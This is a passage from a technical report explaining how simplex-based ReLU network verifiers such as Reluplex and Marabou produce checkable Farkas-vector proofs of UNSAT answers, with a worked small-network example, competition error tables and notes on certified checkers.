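# Proof-producing simplex verification of ReLU networks

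## What does a simplex-based ReLU verifier compute, and why ask it for a proof?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some region. One much-studied case is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. An engineer might want to know that such a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Testers can simulate millions of encounters and still miss one that breaks this rule, because the region contains infinitely many real-valued inputs. A verifier is a program that checks the whole region and either returns an input that breaks the rule or reports that none exists.

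When a verifier finds an offending input, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input and looking at the output. But when it reports that no such input exists, the answer is usually a single word, and a user who doubts it can do little except run a different verifier. Proof production is meant to fix this. As the verifier searches, it writes a record that a separate and much simpler program can use to confirm that no offending input exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou, a 2019 verifier that uses the simplex method for linear constraints and builds on an earlier algorithm called Reluplex. To their knowledge, no neural network verifier had offered it before.

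### The verification query

A ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum b through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns f = max(b, 0). Output neurons return the sum without applying the ReLU. A ReLU is in its active phase when b ≥ 0 and f = b, and in its inactive phase when b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

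A verification query consists of a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The verifier must decide whether some input satisfies all the constraints. If one does, the query is satisfiable (SAT); otherwise it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). The constraints usually describe the negation of the desired property, and when they do, a solution is a counterexample and UNSAT means the property holds. Even when the constraints are only lower and upper bounds on individual inputs and outputs, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

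*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) encodes such a query by giving each hidden neuron two variables, b for the ReLU's input and f for its output. Linear equations connect one layer's f variables to the next layer's b variables, so only the constraints f = ReLU(b) are hard to handle. With V as the column vector of all variables, the linear equations become A·V = 0, and each variable has a lower bound l and an upper bound u. To handle a bias, the encoding replaces the constant d in an equation with an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds both equal d.

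A network small enough to solve by hand shows the encoding. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of one neuron each, and one output:

- b1 = x1 − x2, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

The query asks whether some input with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1] gives an output y in [0.25, 0.5]. The network and these ranges come from Isac and colleagues. The variables in between get loose bounds, [−20, 20] for b1 and b2 and [0, 20] for f1 and f2. In matrix form there are three rows:

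- row 1: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
- row 2: −2·f1 − b2 = 0
- row 3: f2 − y = 0

A person can quickly see that the query is UNSAT. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 1, so f1 is at least 1, so b2 is at most −2, so f2 and y are 0. A solver has to reach this result by mechanical steps, which a proof must later justify.

### Simplex

The simplex method is the standard algorithm for linear programs, which are problems of optimising a linear function subject to linear equations and bounds. A verifier needs only the method's first phase, which decides whether the equations and bounds have a solution.

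Simplex keeps the equations in a tableau, a table in which each row expresses one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are basic and the rest are non-basic. In the example, b1, b2 and y are basic (b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·f1, y = f2), and x1, x2, f1 and f2 are non-basic. The algorithm also keeps an assignment, which gives every variable a current value. All values start at zero, which satisfies every equation but perhaps not every bound. The algorithm then changes the values to bring variables back inside their bounds, keeping every equation satisfied.

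Simplex does this with two operations, updates and pivots. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A basic variable cannot be changed directly, so if one is out of bounds, simplex searches its row for a non-basic variable with slack, meaning one that can move in the helpful direction without leaving its own bounds. A pivot then solves the row for that non-basic variable, so that the two variables swap roles, and substitutes the result into the other rows. Because pivots only scale rows and add multiples of them to one another, the tableau always has the same solutions, and each of its rows is a linear combination of the original rows. The proofs depend on the second fact, because the multipliers of such a combination (a Farkas vector) can serve as evidence of a contradiction.

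In the example, simplex starts with every variable at zero, which puts x1 below its lower bound of 2 and y below its lower bound of 0.25. It first updates x1 to 2, which also raises b1 to 2. The variable y is basic, but f2 in its row can increase up to 20, so simplex pivots y with f2 and raises y to 0.25, which increases f2 as well. Every bound now holds, and would still hold for any value of x2 in its range. Setting x2 to 1 minimizes b1 and gives the following solution.

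| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 | −20 | 20 | 1 |
| f1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| b2 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This assignment satisfies all three equations and all the bounds, but it is not a run of the network, because ReLU(b1) is 1 while f1 is 0, and ReLU(b2) is 0 while f2 is 0.25. Simplex ignores the ReLU constraints, and dropping them can only add solutions. So if the linear part alone is UNSAT, the whole query is UNSAT, but a solution of the linear part shows that the query is SAT only if it also satisfies the ReLU constraints.

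Simplex reports UNSAT in two situations. In the first, some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. In the second, a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its row can move in the direction that would correct it. For example, suppose the query also required b1 ≤ 0. With x1 at 2 and x2 at 1, b1 equals 1, which is too high. Lowering it would require decreasing x1 or increasing x2, but both are already at their limits. Isac and colleagues prove that the second situation always reduces to the first, because the row implies a bound that contradicts the variable's required bound. Here, the row implies b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, which contradicts b1 ≤ 0.

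### From simplex to a search tree

The crude way to handle the ReLUs is to try every combination of phases. Once each ReLU has a phase, f = ReLU(b) becomes a set of linear constraints, and simplex can solve the resulting linear problem. With n ReLUs there are 2^n such problems, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex postpones the choice of phases. It temporarily allows violations of ReLU constraints, as simplex does with bounds, and repairs a violated pair by updating b or f to match the other. Katz and colleagues give an example of a small network with two ReLUs where these repairs find a solution without guessing any phases. On the running example, the repairs cycle. Setting f1 to 1 to match b1 pushes b2 down to −2, so f2 should be 0. But y equals f2, so lowering f2 takes y below its lower bound of 0.25, and raising y again restores f2's old value.

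When the repairs to one pair reach a threshold (Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment), the solver makes a case split. It replaces the query with two copies, one for each phase of that ReLU. The inactive copy gains the bounds b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and the active copy gains the equation f = b and the bound b ≥ 0. Simplex then runs on each copy, and either may need further splits, so the search forms a tree. The query is SAT if any branch yields an assignment that satisfies every ReLU, and UNSAT only if every leaf is UNSAT.

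The example's tree has three leaves. If the first ReLU is inactive, b1 ≤ 0 contradicts row 1, as above. If it is active, the linear part still has a solution (f1 = 1, b2 = −2, f2 = y = 0.25), so the solver splits on the second ReLU. The second ReLU's inactive phase sets f2 to 0, but row 3 makes f2 equal to the output, which is at least 0.25. Its active phase requires b2 ≥ 0, but b2 = −2·f1 is at most −2.

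A solver can often avoid splits by tightening bounds first. It gets an upper bound for the variable on the left of a tableau row by replacing each variable on the right with whichever of its bounds makes the sum largest. Choosing the bounds that make the sum smallest gives a lower bound. In the example, row 1 shows that b1 lies in [1, 4]. A positive lower bound on b forces the ReLU to be active, so f1 also lies in [1, 4], and row 2 puts b2 in [−8, −2]. A negative upper bound on b forces the ReLU to be inactive, so f2 is 0 and y ≥ 0.25 fails without a split. In real networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening had fixed the phase of all the others.

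In 2017 this made a large difference on eight simple satisfiable queries over two ACAS Xu networks. With a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and among the general-purpose solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each and CVC4 and Z3 none. Harder properties took Reluplex far longer. One was that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex returned UNSAT on 41 networks and ran out of time on four, using some 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits. It also found counterexamples in 35 networks to the related claim that this advice never scores worst. Katz and colleagues traced those to the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, which the designers judged acceptable.

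Marabou keeps this scheme but implements it differently. Reluplex ran on a modified copy of GLPK, an open-source linear programming package, whereas Marabou has its own simplex engine and a separate component that handles splits and backtracking. According to Isac and colleagues, the techniques added to Marabou by 2022 included a preprocessing stage before the search, better rules for choosing which ReLU to split, and bound computations borrowed from abstract interpretation, which passes whole ranges of values through the network at once. Each addition makes the solver faster but also adds code that its UNSAT answers depend on.

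### Why an UNSAT answer needs evidence

An UNSAT answer is correct only if the solver closed every leaf of the tree correctly. If it wrongly closes even one leaf among a million, it may miss a real counterexample, and the output will not show the mistake. Arithmetic is the most obvious source of such mistakes. Simplex with exact fractions avoids rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it is at least ten times slower than with floating-point numbers, and a large network can need millions of pivots. Reluplex therefore used floating point and rounded at every step. A pivot divides by a coefficient, so a coefficient of one millionth makes an existing error a million times larger.

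A tiny rounding error can change the solver's answer. Suppose a query on the example asks whether b1 can be as low as 1. It can, but only at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. If rounding has turned row 1 into b1 = 1.0000001·x1 − x2, the smallest possible b1 becomes 1.0000002, and a solver with no tolerance will report UNSAT even though the original query has a solution.

Katz and colleagues guarded against this by checking the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots. They put the current non-basic values into the original equations, recomputed the original basic variables, and added up the differences from the current assignment. If the total passed 10⁻⁶, they rebuilt the tableau from the original one by a shorter sequence of pivots. Most of their runs needed two rebuilds or fewer. But the rebuild also uses floating point, and they acknowledged that the technique "does not guarantee soundness", so the solver's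 answers could still be wrong. Isac and colleagues cite later work on the same danger, Jia and Rinard's 2021 paper *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

The other source of mistakes is ordinary bugs. The best public record of wrong answers comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which verifiers run on the same networks and properties. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so entrants have a strong reason to be careful. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they accept the SAT answer if and only if its counterexample checks out. The 2025 competition checked counterexamples both exactly and with an allowed violation of 10⁻⁶ (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition used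 a stricter procedure (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The incorrect results in the main track were as follows.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
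| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |

The organisers' column counts both wrong answers and SAT answers without a counterexample, so it overstates the number of false verdicts. Agate's 955 come from a tool that its author describes as an early implementation and still a work in progress. The benchmarks and rules changed between the years, so the rise for NeuralSAT and the fall for SobolBox may be weak evidence about either program. Marabou entered in neither year, so these numbers are evidence about the field and not about Marabou itself.

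In the two columns for 2025, each tool's rise in incorrect results under the looser check equals its fall in credited UNSAT answers. SobolBox, for example, went from 1,122 credited UNSAT answers to 740 and gained 382 incorrect results. Across the five tools affected, a tolerance of one millionth changed the scoring of 433 UNSAT answers from correct to incorrect. Many of those answers may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so a query with no exact solution can acquire an approximate one. In 2026 a counterexample therefore had to satisfy the property exactly before it could count against another tool's UNSAT answer. A tool still received full points for a counterexample that missed the output constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴.

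In another respect, the table probably understates the problem. The organisers can catch a false UNSAT answer only if some other tool finds a counterexample, which may not happen on hard queries. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for assuming that verifiers are sound and so counting a property as true when no tool finds a counterexample. They built networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument, ran five leading verifiers on them, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Since UNSAT is the right answer for a robust network, these tests are better at exposing false counterexamples than missed ones.

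Some competition benchmarks come closer to testing for missed counterexamples. SAT ReLU, proposed out of concern that verifiers "may contain bugs", consists of 100 random logic formulas translated into networks. Half the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the right answer is known for each. SoundnessBench includes networks with planted counterexamples that the usual gradient-based attacks have trouble finding. Such benchmarks can reveal that a verifier is unreliable, but users cannot learn from them whether a particular UNSAT answer about their own network is wrong.

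This is much less of a problem for SAT answers. The counterexample is the proof. It is only as long as the network's input, and one run of the network checks it, however buggy the program that found it. Rounding can still cause small problems. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine but not on another, and for 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions they use to replay counterexamples. But any dispute is then about a single point near a boundary, which anyone can inspect.

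The organisers of both competitions eventually want to require solvers to produce proofs for their UNSAT answers. For a simplex-based verifier, the natural candidate for a proof is the search tree, with a checkable reason for the contradiction at each leaf. Such a proof can be enormous. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced polynomial-size proofs for UNSAT queries would show that NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory, and such a method may well be impossible.

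## How does one vector prove that linear constraints have no solution?

At each leaf of the search tree, simplex has reported that the equations A·V = 0 and the bounds l ≤ V ≤ u have no common solution. The evidence is a Farkas vector, a list with one number for each row of A. Multiplying each row by its number and adding the results gives a sum that must equal zero for any solution. If the bounds force that sum to be negative, there is no solution.

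The running example has a leaf where both ReLUs are active. Rows 1 to 3 come from the network, and the two case splits added rows 4 and 5:

- row 1: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
- row 2: −b2 − 2·f1 = 0
- row 3: f2 − y = 0
- row 4: b1 − f1 = 0
- row 5: b2 − f2 = 0

The splits also raised the lower bounds of b1 and b2 to 0. The other bounds are unchanged, with x1 in [2, 3], x2 in [−1, 1], y in [0.25, 0.5], and every b and f at most 20.

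For this leaf, Isac and colleagues give the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). Multiplying out the three rows that it uses gives:

- −2 times row 1: −2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1
- 1 times row 2: −b2 − 2·f1
- −2 times row 4: −2·b1 + 2·f1

Adding these cancels b1 and f1, leaving −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. Since x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1, and the split requires b2 ≥ 0, the three terms on the left are at most −4, 2 and 0. Their sum is therefore at most −2 and cannot equal 0, so the leaf is UNSAT. Rows 3 and 5 have multiplier 0, so the proof does not use the output y, and the leaf would be UNSAT for any range the query set for y.

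### The lemma

Take any vector w with one entry per row. The expression wᵀ·A·V is the sum of the rows after multiplying each by its entry in w. It has the form c₁·v₁ + … + cₙ·vₙ, where v₁ to vₙ are all the variables in V, including the b's and f's. Each variable can sit at either of its bounds regardless of the others, so the largest value of the expression within the bounds is

U(w) = (sum of cᵢ·u(vᵢ) over all i with cᵢ > 0) + (sum of cᵢ·l(vᵢ) over all i with cᵢ < 0).

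Suppose that no variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Then the constraints A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u have no solution if and only if some w makes U(w) negative. This is the variant of Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, that Isac and colleagues adapted to simplex-based verifiers. *PICID* (2025), a later system that uses such proofs to guide its search, relies on the same variant.

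The classical lemma applies to variables with a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound. Either some V ≥ 0 solves A·V = b, or some w makes every entry of wᵀ·A non-negative and wᵀ·b negative. If wᵀ·A has even one negative entry, w is not a valid proof, because the corresponding variable could grow without limit. In a verification query, every variable normally has two finite bounds, so U(w) is finite for any w, and w proves that there is no solution exactly when U(w) is below zero.

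The proof that a negative U(w) rules out a solution is short. Suppose U(w) < 0 and some V satisfies all the constraints.

1. Because A·V = 0, the product wᵀ·A·V is also 0.
2. If cᵢ is positive, then vᵢ ≤ u(vᵢ) gives cᵢ·vᵢ ≤ cᵢ·u(vᵢ).
3. If cᵢ is negative, then vᵢ ≥ l(vᵢ) gives cᵢ·vᵢ ≤ cᵢ·l(vᵢ), because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.
4. If cᵢ is zero, the term is zero.
5. Adding up all the terms gives 0 = wᵀ·A·V ≤ U(w) < 0, which is impossible.

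A checker's correctness depends only on this direction. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) restated it in terms of polynomials and proved it in Imandra, a functional programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They did not formalise the converse there.

The proof also doesn't depend on how w was computed. The solver may have used floating-point numbers or a buggy procedure, and the conclusion still holds as long as the checker computes U(w) correctly from the original rows and valid bounds. Suppose rounding turns the vector above into (−2.001, 1, 0, −2, 0). Then b1 no longer cancels completely, and the sum is −2.001·x1 + 2.001·x2 + 0.001·b1 − b2. Its largest value is −4.002 + 2.001 + 0.02 = −1.981, which is still negative, so the rounded vector is still a valid proof. An error in w can make a proof fail, but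 it cannot make the checker accept a proof that a solvable leaf is UNSAT. Loose bounds make failure more likely. If b1's upper bound were 20,000 instead of 20, the leftover 0.001·b1 could reach 20, and the vector would no longer prove that the leaf is UNSAT.

A leaf usually has many valid vectors. Any positive multiple of a valid vector is valid too, and quite different combinations of rows may also work. Here are some vectors for the both-active leaf:

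| Vector | Sum of the rows | Largest value | Proves UNSAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 | −2 | yes |
| (−2, 1, 0, −2, 1) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − f2 | −2 | yes |
| (−2, 1, 1, −2, 1) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − y | −2.25 | yes |
| (2, −1, 0, 2, 0) | 2·x1 − 2·x2 + b2 | 28 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | f2 − y | 19.75 | no |

The fourth vector is the first with its signs reversed. It gives an equivalent equation but fails the test, because the test uses only the expression's largest value within the bounds, and this expression is positive throughout them. So the signs of a Farkas vector matter even though the rows are equations.

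The choice between valid vectors can affect the rest of the proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the output satisfies y = f2 + 2·f3 and the query requires y ≤ −1. The paper's vector for the leaf combines this output row with the row f1 − b3 = 0, and the largest value of the combination is −2. The output row alone, with multiplier −1, gives −f2 − 2·f3 + y, which is at most −1 because f2 and f3 are never negative. The paper's vector relies on an upper bound for b3 that needs its own proof, while the output row alone doesn't use that bound.

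The condition that no lower bound exceeds its upper bound is necessary. For example, the equation p − q = 0 has no solution when q is in [−10, 10] and p must be at least 1 and at most 0. But a positive multiplier k gives U = 10k, a multiplier of −k gives 9k, and neither is negative. When a query contains such a contradiction, Isac and colleagues record the variable's name as the proof. This happens at one leaf in their version of the running example. They copy the bounds [0.25, 0.5] from y to f2 at the start, so f2 = 0 in the second ReLU's inactive phase contradicts the bounds directly, and the proof is the symbol f2. With the looser bounds used here, f2 = 0 isn't a contradiction by itself, so the leaf needs a vector that picks out row 3, which gives f2 − y ≤ 0 − 0.25.

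### Every UNSAT answer is a pair of crossed bounds

Conversely, a suitable w exists whenever the constraints have no solution, leaving aside the case where some variable's input bounds already contradict each other (l(p) > u(p)), which needs no proof. Isac and colleagues prove this using their Lemma 1, by which every UNSAT answer from simplex corresponds to a variable with contradictory bounds.

Otherwise a basic variable p is outside its bounds and its row is stuck, meaning that no other variable in it can move in the direction that would help. Let the row be p = c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ, with non-basic variables on the right, and suppose that p's current value is below l(p). Then every qⱼ with a positive coefficient is already at its upper bound and every qⱼ with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. But these are exactly the values that make the right side as large as the bounds allow.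 So the row implies an upper bound for p:

(sum of cⱼ·u(qⱼ) over cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ·l(qⱼ) over cⱼ < 0) = current value of p < l(p).

This derived upper bound is below p's lower bound, so no value of p satisfies both. When p is too high and cannot be decreased, the same argument gives a lower bound above u(p).

On the both-active leaf, simplex reaches a tableau with x1 and x2 non-basic, in which the row for b2 is b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. There x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, so b2 = −2, but the split requires b2 ≥ 0. Simplex could increase b2 only by decreasing x1 or increasing x2, and their bounds allow neither. The row therefore implies b2 ≤ −2, which contradicts the split. In the same tableau, f2 and y also equal −2·x1 + 2·x2, so they cannot increase either. The three rows correspond to the three successful vectors in the table above.

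Moving p to the other side of a stuck row gives c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ − p = 0. If p was too low, the largest value of the left side is the derived upper bound of p minus l(p), which the lemma showed is negative. Like every tableau row, this one is a combination wᵀ·A of the original rows, and w is the Farkas vector. If p was too high, the solver reverses all the signs of w, and the largest value becomes u(p) minus the derived lower bound of p.

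The converse follows if simplex always stops. When simplex runs on constraints with no solution, it can't return SAT, because that requires an assignment satisfying every equation and bound. So if it stops, it must return UNSAT, and the stuck row yields a w.

Simplex can cycle through the same tableaus forever if it chooses pivots carelessly. Selection rules such as Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable with the lowest number, prevent this. A run that never returns to the same set of basic variables must end, since there are only finitely many such sets. The example has seven variables and five rows, so it has at most 21 sets. Proofs of Farkas' lemma along these lines are older than neural network verification. In *Solving Inequalities and Proving Farkas' Lemma Made Easy*, Avis and Kaluzny (2002) derive the lemma from the fact that an algorithm similar to Bland's rule stops,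 and they consider the algorithm simple enough for secondary school students who can solve linear equations.

Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann (2026) give a machine-checked version of this argument in *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem*. They start from a simplex algorithm already formalised in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and show that suitable multipliers exist whenever it detects a contradiction. Because the algorithm preprocesses the constraints, much of their work goes into converting those multipliers back into multipliers for the original constraints. Their formalisation covers only constraints with rational numbers, which is enough for a stored network because every finite floating-point weight is rational.

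All of this concerns simplex with exact arithmetic. The converse guarantees that every infeasible leaf has a proof, but Marabou uses floating point, so it may not find one. Real solvers also tighten bounds during the search. If a solver finds a contradiction between two tightened bounds, it needs vectors that trace both back to the original bounds.

### Reading the multipliers from the tableau

Even after thousands of pivots, the solver must be able to identify which combination of the original rows produced the stuck row. Isac and colleagues point out in their Theorem 4 that the tableau itself can hold this information, so the solver doesn't need to store a list of multipliers next to each row and update it at every pivot.

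Before the run, the solver adds a fresh variable to each row: s1 to row 1, s2 to row 2, and so on. The new columns form an identity matrix, with a 1 where a row meets its own variable and 0 everywhere else. In the example, every fresh variable has both bounds equal to 0, so adding them doesn't change the problem. In a network with biases, the fresh variables are also used to represent the constants. If the first neuron were b1 = x1 − x2 + 0.5, row 1 would be x1 − x2 − b1 + s1 = 0 with s1 fixed at 0.5.

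The initial tableau can be written as [C | I], where C holds the original coefficients and I is the identity block. Each pivot multiplies the whole tableau from the left by a matrix, so after any number of pivots the tableau equals [E·C | E], where E is the product of those matrices. Row k of E contains the multipliers that combine the original rows into row k of the current tableau, so the solver can copy them without further calculation.

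On the both-active leaf, row 1 becomes b1 = x1 − x2 + s1 and row 4 becomes f1 = b1 + s4. Row 2 becomes b2 = −2·f1 + s2. Substituting the first two into the third gives

b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·s1 + s2 − 2·s4.

The coefficients of s1 to s5 are −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, which is the Farkas vector from the start of this section.

If the first neuron had a bias of 0.5, the same vector would still work. The sum would gain the term −2·s1 = −1, so its largest value would drop from −2 to −3. This is correct, because b1 would then be at least 1.5 and b2 at most −3.

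### What checking one vector costs

To check a vector w, a program computes wᵀ·A, multiplies each coefficient by its variable's upper or lower bound, depending on the coefficient's sign, and tests whether the sum is negative. With m rows and n variables, this takes at most m·n multiplications for wᵀ·A and n more for the bounds. Most entries of A are zero, and a program that skips them does far less work. The example's matrix has 35 entries, of which 11 are non-zero, and the calculation for the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) uses only seven of those. The result has three non-zero coefficients, so the bounds need three more multiplications.

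An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. Before any case splits, this gives 305 rows and 610 variables, not counting the fresh variables. The matrix has about 186,000 entries, of which only about 13,300 are non-zero. The Farkas vector has 305 entries, plus one for every row that a case split adds. Simplex may have needed many pivots to find the vector, but the checker repeats none of them. The checker also never divides, which Isac and colleagues count as an advantage for numerical stability.

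A check this simple can use exact arithmetic, but it runs more slowly. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) wrote a checker in Imandra with exact numbers and tested it on proofs for ACAS Xu networks. It was about 150 times slower than the floating-point checker in C++, but took less than 40 minutes on every proof tested. On 90 queries about a robot navigation network, the 2024 version by Desmartin and colleagues averaged about 106 seconds per proof, against 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. These times are for whole proofs, and Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the 2024 gap comes from data structures they chose to make the checker easier to verify, so the slowdown from exact arithmetic alone is probably a good deal smaller.

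## How does the solver build these vectors while it tightens bounds?

The vectors so far rely only on ground bounds, which come from the query, a case split, or a ReLU lemma that the proof has already justified. The solver also derives tighter bounds as it runs, called dynamic bounds, and the contradiction it finds often involves them. The checker starts with only the ground bounds, so the vector in the proof has to work without the dynamic ones.

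Suppose the solver has derived f1 ≥ 1 on the leaf where both ReLUs are active. Row 2 then gives b2 = −2·f1 ≤ −2, which contradicts b2 ≥ 0. But the vector for row 2 alone, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), does not prove the contradiction. It gives −2·f1 − b2, whose largest value within the ground bounds is 0, because the ground lower bound of f1 is still 0. A valid vector must also include the rows used to derive f1 ≥ 1.

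Isac and colleagues show how to find such a vector when the solver tightens bounds by interval propagation, the row-by-row method that puts b1 in [1, 4] in the running example. For a tableau row x = c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ, the new upper bound is

u′(x) := (sum of cⱼ·u′(qⱼ) over cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ·l′(qⱼ) over cⱼ < 0).

The primes mark the tightest bounds the solver currently has, whether ground or dynamic. The solver keeps a new upper bound only if it is smaller than the old one. Swapping u′ and l′ on the right-hand side gives the formula for a lower bound.

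One simplex run can include many thousands of tightenings, and many of them don't contribute to the final contradiction. On the both-active leaf, for instance, the solver may also derive b1 ≤ 4 and f1 ≤ 4, which the proof doesn't need. Storing one vector for each tightening would let a checker replay the whole chain, but many of those vectors would be unnecessary.

### Two vectors per variable

Isac and colleagues store two vectors for each variable x, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. They write these as f_u(x) and f_l(x), but this report uses wᵤ(x) and wₗ(x) to avoid confusion with the ReLU outputs. When the solver tightens a bound, it overwrites that bound's vector. Each vector refers only to the original rows and the ground bounds, however many dynamic bounds the solver used to derive the current bound.

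To get a bound from a vector w, note that every solution satisfies wᵀ·A·V = 0, and therefore

x = wᵀ·A·V + x.

The largest value of the right-hand side within the ground bounds is an upper bound for x, and the smallest is a lower bound. The zero vector gives x = x, which proves x's ground bounds, so all vectors start at zero.

Desmartin and colleagues describe the same idea as a proof by contradiction. To prove x ≤ a, they add x > a to the constraints and show that no solution remains. By the version of Farkas' lemma that they quote, a suitable vector exists whenever the linear constraints imply x ≤ a. So one vector is enough to prove any such bound, however many steps the solver took to reach it.

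When the solver tightens an upper bound with the row above, it updates the vector in the same way as the bound:

wᵤ(x) := (sum of cⱼ·wᵤ(qⱼ) over cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ·wₗ(qⱼ) over cⱼ < 0) + coef(row).

For a lower bound, the two kinds of vector swap places:

wₗ(x) := (sum of cⱼ·wₗ(qⱼ) over cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼ·wᵤ(qⱼ) over cⱼ < 0) + coef(row).

Here coef(row) is the list of multipliers that combines the original rows into c₁·q₁ + … + cₖ·qₖ − x. The solver reads these multipliers from the columns of the fresh variables. Their signs depend on which variable it is tightening. Row 3 of the example is f2 − y = 0, so its multiplier is 1 when the solver tightens y, which needs the expression f2 − y, and −1 when it tightens f2, which needs y − f2.

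For the both-active leaf, assume that the solver makes its two case splits before tightening anything. Three tightenings then lead to the contradiction:

| Row used | New bound | New vector | Right-hand side it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 = x1 − x2 (row 1) | b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | wₗ(b1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | x1 − x2 |
| f1 = b1 (row 4) | f1 ≥ 1 | wₗ(f1) = wₗ(b1) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | x1 − x2 |
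| b2 = −2·f1 (row 2) | b2 ≤ −2 | wᵤ(b2) = −2·wₗ(f1) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 |

The last column contains only inputs. The solver derived f1 ≥ 1 from a dynamic bound on b1, but the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) proves it directly from x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1. If simplex has already pivoted to a row that expresses b2 in terms of the inputs, tightening b2's bound once with that row gives the same vector for b2.

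### From two bounds to one contradiction

The solver reports UNSAT when some variable has l′(x) > u′(x). It then subtracts one vector from the other, and w = wᵤ(x) − wₗ(x) is the proof for the leaf. This works because

wᵀ·A·V = (wᵤ(x)ᵀ·A·V + x) − (wₗ(x)ᵀ·A·V + x) ≤ u′(x) − l′(x) < 0

for every V within the ground bounds. On the both-active leaf, the lower bound b2 ≥ 0 comes from the split and has the zero vector. Subtracting it leaves (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), the vector whose largest value was −2 in the earlier check.

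The same subtraction works at the other two leaves. Their vectors are shorter because fewer splits have added rows.

| Leaf | Contradiction | Vector for the upper bound | Vector for the lower bound | Proof | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first ReLU inactive | 1 ≤ b1 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| first active, second inactive | 0.25 ≤ f2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.25 |
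| both active | 0 ≤ b2 ≤ −2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2 |

The solver could also continue past b2 on the both-active leaf. Tightening f2 with row 5 and then y with row 3 gives the other two valid vectors found earlier for this leaf, so the proof it writes depends on which contradiction it detects first.

### Why the vectors always work

Theorem 3 of Isac and colleagues gives the general result for constraints A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, where A is an m × n matrix. For any dynamic bounds the solver has reached by interval propagation, each variable has two vectors of length m from which one can efficiently compute its dynamic bounds, using only A and the ground bounds. The solver can construct these vectors during the simplex run.

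The proof is an induction on the number of tightenings. It shows that for every variable x and every V within the ground bounds,

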